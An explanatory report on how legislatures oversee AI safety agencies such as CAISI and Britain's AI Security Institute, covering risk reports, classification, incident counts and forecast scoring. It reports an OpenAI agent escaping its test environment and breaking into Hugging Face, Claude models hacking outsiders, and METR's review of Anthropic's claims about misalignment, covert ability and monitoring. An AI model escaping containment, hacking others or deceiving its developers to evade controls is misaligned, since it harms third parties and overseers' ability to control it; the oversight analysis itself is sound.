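# Legislative Oversight of AI Safety Agencies: Risk Reports, Emergency Orders, Money and Classified Matters

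## What AI safety agencies do and why legislatures oversee them

An AI safety agency is a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises on, or regulates, their most serious risks. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day. Several US bills set the threshold for these models at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Britain and the United States announced the first two such agencies in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments followed.

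In legislative oversight, an elected legislature finds out what the executive does, judges it and changes it. An AI safety agency is subject to oversight, like other agencies, because it spends public money and its findings may affect whether a company can sell a product. It also needs oversight because the public can't see some of its work. A detailed record of how a model helped a tester towards a pathogen is the best evidence that the agency did its job, but nobody would want it published, so somebody outside the agency has to be able to read it.

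### Three agencies

The American agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards body in the Commerce Department. Its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also examines foreign models for backdoors and other covert behaviour. American companies submit their models under voluntary agreements, so nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre answers to Congress through the Commerce Secretary.

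Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models for cyber risk using narrow tasks, which each target a specific skill at one of four levels of difficulty, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with weaknesses. On a range, the model has to plan and carry out a long attack from start to finish. Like its American counterpart, CAISI, the institute has no regulatory powers, though Transformer judges it the more influential of the two. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. The institute answers to Parliament through its Secretary of State, and a House of Commons select committee on science and technology follows its work.

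The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which regulates general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American bills. The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. The elected European Parliament can question commissioners and dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it has no say over who runs the Office.

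What overseers have to worry about depends on an agency's powers. With CAISI or the British institute, the likely failure is that ministers ignore a correct warning or keep it from the public. A body that can order a model off the market may also get the order wrong.

### CAISI to late 2026

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. Early on, the institute issued draft guidance for developers and ran a joint test with its British counterpart, according to NIST announcements. The next administration kept the institute, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to FedScoop, the body's main role stayed more or less the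 same. At a House hearing some months later, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for writing CAISI into law, saying it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed but wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards.

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director of CAISI. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July; the Commerce Department confirmed the departure to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been acting head of CAISI. In May the Commerce Department took down without explanation a web page about CAISI's testing agreements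 with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, and the motive was fear that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

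CAISI still published some findings during the halt. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that it rated as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, appeared the same month. Two publications are too few to show a rule of releasing findings on foreign competitors and withholding those on American products, but such a rule would be hard to defend as a security measure. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained in August that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject that the administration had told it to study in the AI Action Plan.

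On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (The older and better-known abbreviation, CAISI, serves here for the whole period.)

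The chain of command then changed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to co-manage the centre six months before. On 8 November the Associated Press, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and The Information on a White House official. In both accounts CAISI moves closer to the White House, but the exact arrangement is unclear.

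Critics told the AP that findings on cybersecurity or bioweapons could now be altered or toned down before they reach the public, in deference to the technology industry. Others thought an agency closer to the president might get more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information similarly said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to the decision-makers.

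There is evidence for both views. CAISI did lack influence. According to Transformer, its staff seem to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced it offline, and the results had little effect on the decision. Closeness to the head of government need not ruin a testing body either, since the British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. But the June halt came from one of the two officials to whom CAISI's leaders would now report, which gives the critics some evidence for their suspicion. CAISI has never been legally independent, since it has always worked under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. An informal reporting line does remove the paper trail, because a formal transfer produces a document that a committee can ask for, while a request to keep the White House informed may produce none.

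### Why overseers start behind

A legislature knows less than the expert body it oversees and relies on records that the body writes and keeps. Max Weber observed a century ago that officials guard their specialist knowledge from parliaments partly because it is a source of power. This problem is especially difficult in AI testing. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but that finding holds only for CAISI's own set of tests. A legislator who wants to know whether the tests were hard enough has to read the technical appendices of the full assessment, which are unavailable when a report is unpublished.

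Governments can also keep the rules of testing from the public. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released the text a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

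### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators have two broad ways to make up for the disadvantage, usually known by the names that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz used in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. It reads documents, holds hearings and commissions studies, hoping to catch violations and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions and complain about them to the agency, the courts or the legislature. Members then respond to the complaints.

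McCubbins and Schwartz argued, against scholars who thought Congress neglected oversight, that it preferred alarms to patrols for sensible reasons. Members on patrol spend much of their time examining conduct that has hurt no voter, which earns them little credit. Because patrols only sample conduct, they also miss violations that voters do care about. Alarms shift most of the work of watching to the people affected, and a member who steps in after a complaint earns a constituent's gratitude. McCubbins and Schwartz added that alarms can also serve the law better, since statutes are often vague and complaints reveal where the vagueness causes harm. The preference is only a tendency, however. Joel Aberbach found in *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) that congressional committees greatly increased their oversight hearings during the 1970s.

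Congress acted on CAISI in 2026 mostly in response to alarming news. On 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", citing the Wall Street Journal for the halt (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna's letter to Lutnick in August also drew on press reports. The two members wrote to different officials about much the same problem, which suggests that Congress was unsure who was in charge. In November, 26 House members formed a caucus on AI safety. According to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), its founders cited a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

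These alarms worked because people outside government could see the problem. Outsiders often cannot see failures in model testing. A farmer whose subsidy does not arrive notices and knows whom to write to, but if a tester misses a model's ability to help with a nerve agent, nobody outside the agency knows until someone uses it. The companies know a good deal about the tests, but they have a reason to complain only when a test is too strict. Staff who notice a failure may break the law by describing it if the work is secret. The case for routine inspection is therefore stronger for an AI safety agency than McCubbins and Schwartz's general argument would suggest, even though the political rewards for inspection are no greater.

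### How classification works

Governments classify information to limit who may see it when its release could damage national security. In the United States, the president sets most of the rules. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets out the system, and a president can amend or replace it without a vote in Congress. Nuclear weapons data are the main exception because a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, protects them.

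The power to classify something for the first time belongs to the president, the vice president, the heads of designated agencies and officials to whom they delegate it. An official who uses it has to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the expected damage fixes the level:

- Confidential, for damage to national security.
- Secret, for serious damage.
- Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage.

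Far more people classify "derivatively". They quote or summarise material that is already classified and carry its marking to the new document, so one decision to classify a test method can spread to every report that describes it. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. Outsiders can seldom check whether officials obey, because the evidence is itself classified.

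To read a classified file, a person needs both a security clearance and a "need-to-know", which means that an authorised holder of the information has decided that the person requires it for a particular government task. Special access programmes impose stricter controls than the classification level alone would require, often including a list of named people. Only a few senior US officials, among them the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one. A similar system of compartments protects intelligence sources and methods. Britain uses three classification levels (Official, Secret and Top Secret) and the same need-to-know principle.

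CAISI's published mission covers unclassified evaluations, so its silence in June came from an instruction to stop publishing. A committee could request the withheld unclassified reports without raising any question of clearance. By contrast, the NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share assessments from the classified process under Order 14409, even with AI developers and researchers.

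### What a legislature can review

Legislatures can review an AI safety agency's reports, emergency orders, money and appointments, contracts, and secret work. The main report is the annual risk report, which the law requires the agency to send and which covers AI risks and the agency's own work. Where a government can immediately suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent grave risk, the legislature can examine each emergency order and decide in advance how long one may last without its consent. Control over money is the legislature's oldest means of oversight, and it is accompanied by the power to confirm or question appointees. Contracts matter because agencies pay outside evaluators to do some of the testing, and because the government also buys from the companies whose models it tests. A legislature usually reviews secret work through a few members who may read the material but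 may not tell their colleagues what is in it.

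## What an annual AI risk report should contain

An annual risk report gives legislators regular information from an AI safety agency, even when no one has raised an alarm. The law requiring the report must specify who writes it, when it is due, who receives it, what it covers and what form it takes. If any of these is poorly specified, an agency can comply fully while telling the legislature very little. Several texts that circulated in Congress in 2026 would require such a report from CAISI, and California and New York have enacted narrower reporting duties.

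### The duties in the bills and state laws

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Every year the Secretary of Commerce would send the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee a report containing:

- the centre's budget;
- an account of its consultations with other departments and the intelligence agencies;
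- its goals, priorities and metrics;
- a comparison of American AI capabilities with those of foreign adversaries;
- gaps in its staff, and ways to fill them;
- new capabilities that could affect national or economic security, whether AI systems have them already or may plausibly have them in the coming years.

This would tell a committee a fair amount about how the centre is run. Only the last item is directly about risk, and no item covers the number of models tested, the results, or the evaluations that the centre finished but did not release. Another clause lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation. If officials ordered another halt like the one in June 2026, the Secretary could satisfy every item on the list without mentioning it.

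The risk report for a fiscal year is due 90 days after the president submits that year's budget, which is supposed to happen in the February before the year begins. Presidents often submit the budget late, which would push back the report's deadline too. The first deadline in the text, for fiscal 2027, has in effect passed, because that year began on 1 October 2026. The first deadline the department could meet is for fiscal 2028, which would fall in early May 2027 if the president submits the budget on time.

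The substitute does not specify what form the report should take. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act of 2022 would fill part of the gap, since it requires agencies to send most statutory reports to the Government Publishing Office for posting online. Agencies may first remove anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. The substitute exempts everything that companies give the centre for its work, so the online version could contain little about the models themselves.

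A more demanding text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of 2 June from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its annual report is much like the one in H.R. 9363 and has the same schedule, but the centre's director would submit it instead of the Secretary. That is an improvement, because a cabinet secretary has more reason than a technical director to soften a finding that embarrasses the administration. The director would also assess computing, energy, chip supply and the workforce. (The drafting is still rough. One item covers "strategic bottlenecks" identified under a paragraph that turns out to be about red-teaming, or adversarial testing.)

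The draft would also require separate reports that deal more directly with safety. By 1 January 2028, and every year after that, the director would send Congress and the president anonymised totals of "critical safety incidents". The term covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), failure of measures meant to reduce a model's risks, and loss of control of a model. A companion report to Congress, due the same day, would identify definitions that need updating and gaps in the director's legal powers. Large developers would also have to hire licensed outside auditors every six months, and the centre would publish summaries of the combined audit findings with its own responses.

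Those audit summaries could be the most useful documents, since they would draw on inspections of every large developer. They are also the easiest to delay, because the draft requires them to be "periodic" without fixing an interval. The director decides their form and what to redact. The sections requiring the incident reports and the audits would expire three years after enactment, so an act passed in 2027 would produce at most three incident reports.

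The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, would also give CAISI a legal basis. The only yearly report it requires on the centre is a summary of contributions from the members of an advisory consortium of companies, universities and others. It also requires, within a year, a one-off progress report on testing facilities and a report on regulatory obstacles to AI from the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. The bill would not entitle the committees to a report on what the testers found.

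California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general has a similar duty to report on disclosures by whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, makes a new office in the Department of Financial Services responsible for yearly reporting. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has not yet issued a report.

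| Text | Who reports | First date | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 substitute | Commerce Secretary | May 2027 at the earliest | Budget, goals and metrics, foreign comparison, staffing, emerging capabilities |
| Great American AI Act draft, annual report | Centre's director | May 2027 at the earliest | Much the same, plus computing, energy and chips |
| Great American AI Act draft, January reports | Centre's director | 1 January 2028 | Incident totals; gaps in legal powers |
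| S. 3952 | Director of NIST | One year after enactment | Contributions of consortium members |
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | From 1 January 2027 | Incident totals |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | After 1 January 2027 | Yearly report by the new office |

California and the federal draft define "critical safety incident" differently. In California, stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The federal draft does not require an injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably count under the draft, but lawyers could dispute whether it counts in California. The state and federal governments might therefore receive quite different totals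 for the same year.

The draft might also stop the state reports. For three years, it would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not rules on what happens after a model is deployed. SB 53 contains both kinds of rules, so courts would have to decide which of its duties remained enforceable.

### The report that the president commissioned

While these texts were pending, a presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on 15 October 2026 to commission a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both civilian and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". On paper, this list is better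 than the one in H.R. 9363, which doesn't mention control of models.

Congress has no say in the council, the task force or the task force's report. The president set up the council by executive order, and it advises him, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The task force has no statutory authority either, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, says the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That deadline falls on 12 February 2027 if counted from the October meeting at which the task force adopted its charter. The president can extend the deadline, narrow the subject or never ask for a second edition.

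The task force will also collect information that a legislature would want. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Great American draft would require comparable warnings to be included in a yearly total for Congress, but the executive has no such duty for a system it builds for its own use.

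The council's work can be made public. PCAST's predecessor under President Biden considered an AI report for approval in a livestreamed meeting on 23 April 2024, according to the minutes in PCAST (2025). The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally opens the meetings and papers of such councils to the public, with exceptions that include national security. It also requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress, within a year of a public report from a presidential advisory committee, what the administration proposes to do about the recommendations or why it will do nothing. This duty doesn't apply to private reports, which gives the administration a reason not to publish. The White House's secrecy about its testing framework also makes publication seem less likely.

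### Three older reports

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and other civil uses of radioactive material, has reported "abnormal occurrences" to Congress since the 1970s. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 defines these as unscheduled events that the Commission judges significant for public health or safety. For each one, the report must give the date and place, the nature and probable consequences, the cause, and any action to prevent a repeat. The Commission must also publicize the basic facts as widely as it reasonably can within 15 days of learning of the event.

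A legislator can use an entry like this. It gives the location, so a member knows whose constituents are affected, and it gives the cause and the remedy, so a committee can ask a year later whether the remedy worked. The Commission also publishes the criteria it applies, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward case. Anonymised totals, as in SB 53 and the federal draft, provide almost none of this. Anonymity may not protect companies much anyway, since so few build frontier models that a reader could often guess which one had the incident. An agency worried about such guesses will remove even more detail.

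The nuclear report also has a weakness in its high threshold. In most recent years, nearly all the entries have concerned medical uses of radioactive material, such as a wrong dose, and few or none have concerned reactors. A reader could learn little about the hazard for which the Commission is best known. An AI agency that reported only disasters would have the same problem, so a threshold low enough to include near misses is worth the extra entries.

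The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* carries weight because the Fed's chair has to defend it. The Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 required the central bank to report to Congress twice a year, and current law also requires the chair to testify before the House and Senate banking committees. Investors and reporters follow the testimony closely, and committee members are likely to ask about any weak passage in the report.

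One part of the Fed's report did become outdated. The 1978 act required the Fed to announce target ranges for the growth of money and credit, and it kept doing so long after the ranges had stopped guiding its decisions. It dropped them in 2000, when the legal requirement lapsed, and acknowledged that they had not been useful benchmarks for many years. AI metrics will become outdated faster. Every new model may pass a test that most models failed two years ago, so a law that named particular tests would soon require results that are no longer informative. A safer law would require the agency to explain each change of metric and report the old and new metrics side by side for a year.

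Of the three, the US intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* is the closest in subject. In January 2019 intelligence chiefs publicly contradicted President Trump on Iran and North Korea, and the following year there was no public hearing or public assessment. Congress then passed a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to submit the report by the first Monday in February and to testify in open session if the committees ask. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex only to protect sources and methods.

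The law preserved the report but let the executive decide its contents. The 2025 edition put drug cartels and other criminal groups first and omitted climate change, which earlier editions had covered. No rule requires the agencies to explain why they drop a subject, so readers can't tell whether these judgements were sound. Many of the assessment's statements are also so vague that they are hard to get wrong, such as the statement that a rival state "will continue" to seek influence. A list of required headings would deal with the unexplained omissions, but the agency would also have to make its forecasts more specific.

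### Incidents need a denominator

Suppose an agency counts 40 incidents from 10 developers in one year and 60 incidents from 30 developers in the next. A report that gives only the totals shows a 50% increase, but the number of incidents per developer has fallen by half, from 4 to 2.

Even the rate per developer can mislead. If the original 10 developers again have 40 incidents in the second year and the 20 newcomers have one each, the total is still 60 and the average still 2, but no developer has become safer. The average fell because small firms with few users joined. An agency can guard against this by reporting the developers present in both years separately, which adds one line to a table.

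The number of developers is a crude measure, since one company may run a few test systems and another may have agents working for millions of customers. Hours of agent use or the number of models deployed would be fairer. Companies may regard usage figures as trade secrets, but an agency could publish them as industry totals or in broad ranges. The advantage of counting developers is that the agency will already know the number, because the law has to define who must report.

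The incident count in the numerator can also mislead. Better monitoring and protections for staff who report incidents both raise the count, so a rising rate can reflect more honest reporting rather than more danger. If a committee punishes every rise, agencies and companies will learn to look less hard. The Great American draft's totals cover only incidents that the director has reviewed. The director must review every report from a developer but may ignore one from a member of the public, so a director short of staff could lower the published total by leaving the public's reports unread. The agency should publish the number of reports received as well as the number reviewed.

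### Forecasts that can be scored

H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Secretary to describe capabilities that AI systems may "plausibly" acquire in the "upcoming years". No later event could prove such a statement wrong. A forecast is checkable when it has a date, a probability and a question that outsiders can settle, such as whether a publicly available model will complete a particular simulated cyberattack without human help by 31 December.

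The usual measure for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each forecast is a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and each outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

A hypothetical agency gave three events probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Only the second happened.

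| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | No (0) | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.313 |

Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better. Two of the agency's three forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent, but its one confident mistake outweighed them. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anybody. An event with a true probability of 0.9 still fails to happen one time in ten, so a committee would want several dozen questions over several years before drawing conclusions.

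The score suits official use because an agency can't improve its expected result by misstating its opinion. If it believes an event has probability *p* but publishes *q*, its expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The choice of *q* doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. An agency that exaggerates a danger to win a larger budget, or plays one down to please a minister, should expect a worse score.

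A serious objection to scoring forecasts is that a good warning may prevent the harm it predicts, which makes the forecast look wrong. This affects forecasts of model capabilities less than forecasts of attacks, because a warning seldom stops a capability from being developed. For harms, the agency can forecast the chance of an attack if the government takes no new measures, and leave the forecast unscored if the government acts. An agency could also inflate its score by choosing easy questions, so the committee or outside experts should pick some of them.

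A directive already ties the terms US intelligence agencies use for probability to numerical ranges, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. An AI safety agency could publish the numbers instead of the words and begin each annual report by scoring the previous year's forecasts.

### Late, unread and routine

A good deal of evidence supports scepticism about all such reports. A federal review under Vice President Al Gore put the number Congress asks for above 5,000 in 1993, and David Fahrenthold of the *Washington Post* found in 2014 that Congress was expecting 4,291 reports from 466 agencies and nonprofit bodies, far more than any committee can read. Evidence on readership is mostly anecdotal, but nearly all of it suggests that officials compile many of these reports because a statute requires them, and that congressional staff file them away.

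Few figures exist on how often reports are late across the whole government, and the best evidence comes from individual reports. A 1986 law requires the president to submit a national security strategy every year, but presidents produced only seven between 2001 and 2025. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a climate assessment at least every four years. The first came out in 2000. A federal judge ruled in 2007 that the government had unlawfully missed the next deadline, and the second full assessment appeared in 2009. In 2025 the administration dismissed the several hundred authors working on the sixth. Neither law sets an automatic penalty for missing a deadline, and both reports matter far more to the public than most of the 4,291.

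Congress has tried to cut back on the reports it requires. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 ended a long list of recurring reports after four years unless Congress acted to keep them, and a 2014 law removed or trimmed a few dozen more. The 1995 act also changed the nuclear abnormal occurrence report from quarterly to annual. The act was indiscriminate enough to include the Federal Reserve's report, which Congress restored before the end of 2000. This is mildly reassuring, since legislators noticed the loss of a report they used.

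There is a strong case for requiring fewer reports from CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it a "tiny" division, and the people who can explain a test result also run the tests, so writing reports takes them away from testing. The Great American draft would still require an annual report, an incident report, a report on legal gaps and the audit summaries. Other parts of the draft call for studies of testbeds and of the security of model weights. The incident report and the report on legal gaps are due on the same day and draw on the same files, so they could be combined.

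An annual report can be useful even if legislators don't read it. The agency has to keep records of incidents to fill in a table of them, and a committee can use those records when it becomes interested. Journalists, rival companies and campaign groups may also read the report and point members to the important passages. This is another example of fire-alarm oversight, and it depends on the report being published.

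A short annual report with fixed tables would serve legislators better than a long one. It should list every evaluation the agency completed, including unpublished ones, and set out the year's incidents with the totals needed to calculate rates, the agency's forecasts with a score for last year's, and what ministers did with its advice. Urgent news should be reported separately, on the model of the nuclear rule that the public learns of a serious event within 15 days. This would also help keep the annual report short.

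## How a committee can check the report

A law can make an agency send a report, but it seldom makes the committee that receives it do anything. The checking falls to a handful of staff. They can do it in about eight months, which leaves time to act before the next report arrives. For a report delivered in May, the steps might run like this:

| Step | When | What the committee does | Where it usually fails |
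|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review | May | Compares the report with the list in the law and with last year's edition | Staff cover too many subjects and read only the summary |
| Written questions | Late May | Sends numbered questions with a date for reply | Answers come late or skip the hard questions |
| Test data | June | Asks for methods, full results and unpublished evaluations | The agency cites company secrets |
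| Hearing | July | Questions officials, then outside witnesses | Members make speeches, and nobody has seen the data |
| Subpoena | After a refusal | Orders documents or testimony | The majority won't vote for it, or the courts take years |
| Published response | September | States what it accepts, what it doubts and what should change | Nobody writes it |
| Follow-up | January | Checks what the agency promised against what it did | The staff member who remembers has left |

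### Staff review and written questions

A committee can find a good deal by comparing a report with the previous edition, and this takes no technical training. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its second risk report, which was 186 pages long. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also noted that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automatic filters, which made its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. A committee aide could write a question about each change.

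Questions work best when they are specific and have a deadline. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister about the Hugging Face break-in. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked what reporting requirements cover such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who had taken a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. The letter requested answers by 18 September and included a promise to publish them.

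On that day a different minister, McDonald (2026), answered in detail the questions about Clifford, who had by then resigned. McDonald gave dates and listed the decisions Clifford had to stay out of, but left the AI safety questions for the AI minister to answer separately. A committee would do better to send a separate letter on each subject, so that a full reply about a conflict of interest can't substitute for a reply about safety.

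American members seem to have got less. Senator Budd asked in June about CAISI's publication halt, and Representative Khanna asked in August. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 24 September Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers. No public reply to any of the three was known by early December. In November ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, so any private answer to Budd or Khanna had changed little. Young had asked for a meeting between other people, so his request could easily be met without telling Congress anything.

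The law partly explains the silence. In a 2017 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that individual members of Congress have no power to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee delegates it. Officials who accept that view treat replying to a member's letter as a courtesy. A 1928 statute does entitle any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, to information from an agency, but administrations of both parties have disputed that courts can enforce this right.

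A prompt answer can also be wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Committees should print corrections next to the original answers so that readers find both.

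### Asking for the test data

Written answers are still the agency's own account. To check them, a committee needs some of the raw logs. It also needs to know which evaluations the agency finished but left out of the report, what tools and how much time the model had, and how many times the testers ran each task. A reported failure means little without the number of attempts, because a model that fails a task on one attempt may succeed on the fiftieth.

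The agency will probably object that the data belong to the companies. In the United States, this objection is weaker than it sounds, because the exemption in H.R. 9363 applies to the Freedom of Information Act, which expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. A stronger objection is that developers give CAISI access voluntarily and may give less if they expect members of Congress to read the results. A committee can lower that risk by having a few staff read the material at the agency and take away only notes that the agency has checked for trade secrets.

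### What METR found in a fuller version

CAISI has not yet produced an annual report under any of the pending bills, so the closest test is a review of a company's report. In October 2026, three researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. They worked only from the company's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For an earlier review of sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR had also received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company, but none of its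 conclusions.

Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low. Among other claims, this conclusion depends heavily on three: the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour unnoticed is very unlikely, and safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less trust in the safeguards and the training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. The internal version contained examples that the company had left out of the public one, and after reading them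 the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A legislator with only the public version would have seen a "low" rating and a long description of monitoring, with no way to tell that the description made the monitoring sound better than it was. Asking METR whether it agreed with the rating would not have helped much, because METR did agree. Asking why the reviewer agrees is more useful. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the rating may no longer hold when the next model comes out, while good safeguards could keep the risk low for longer.

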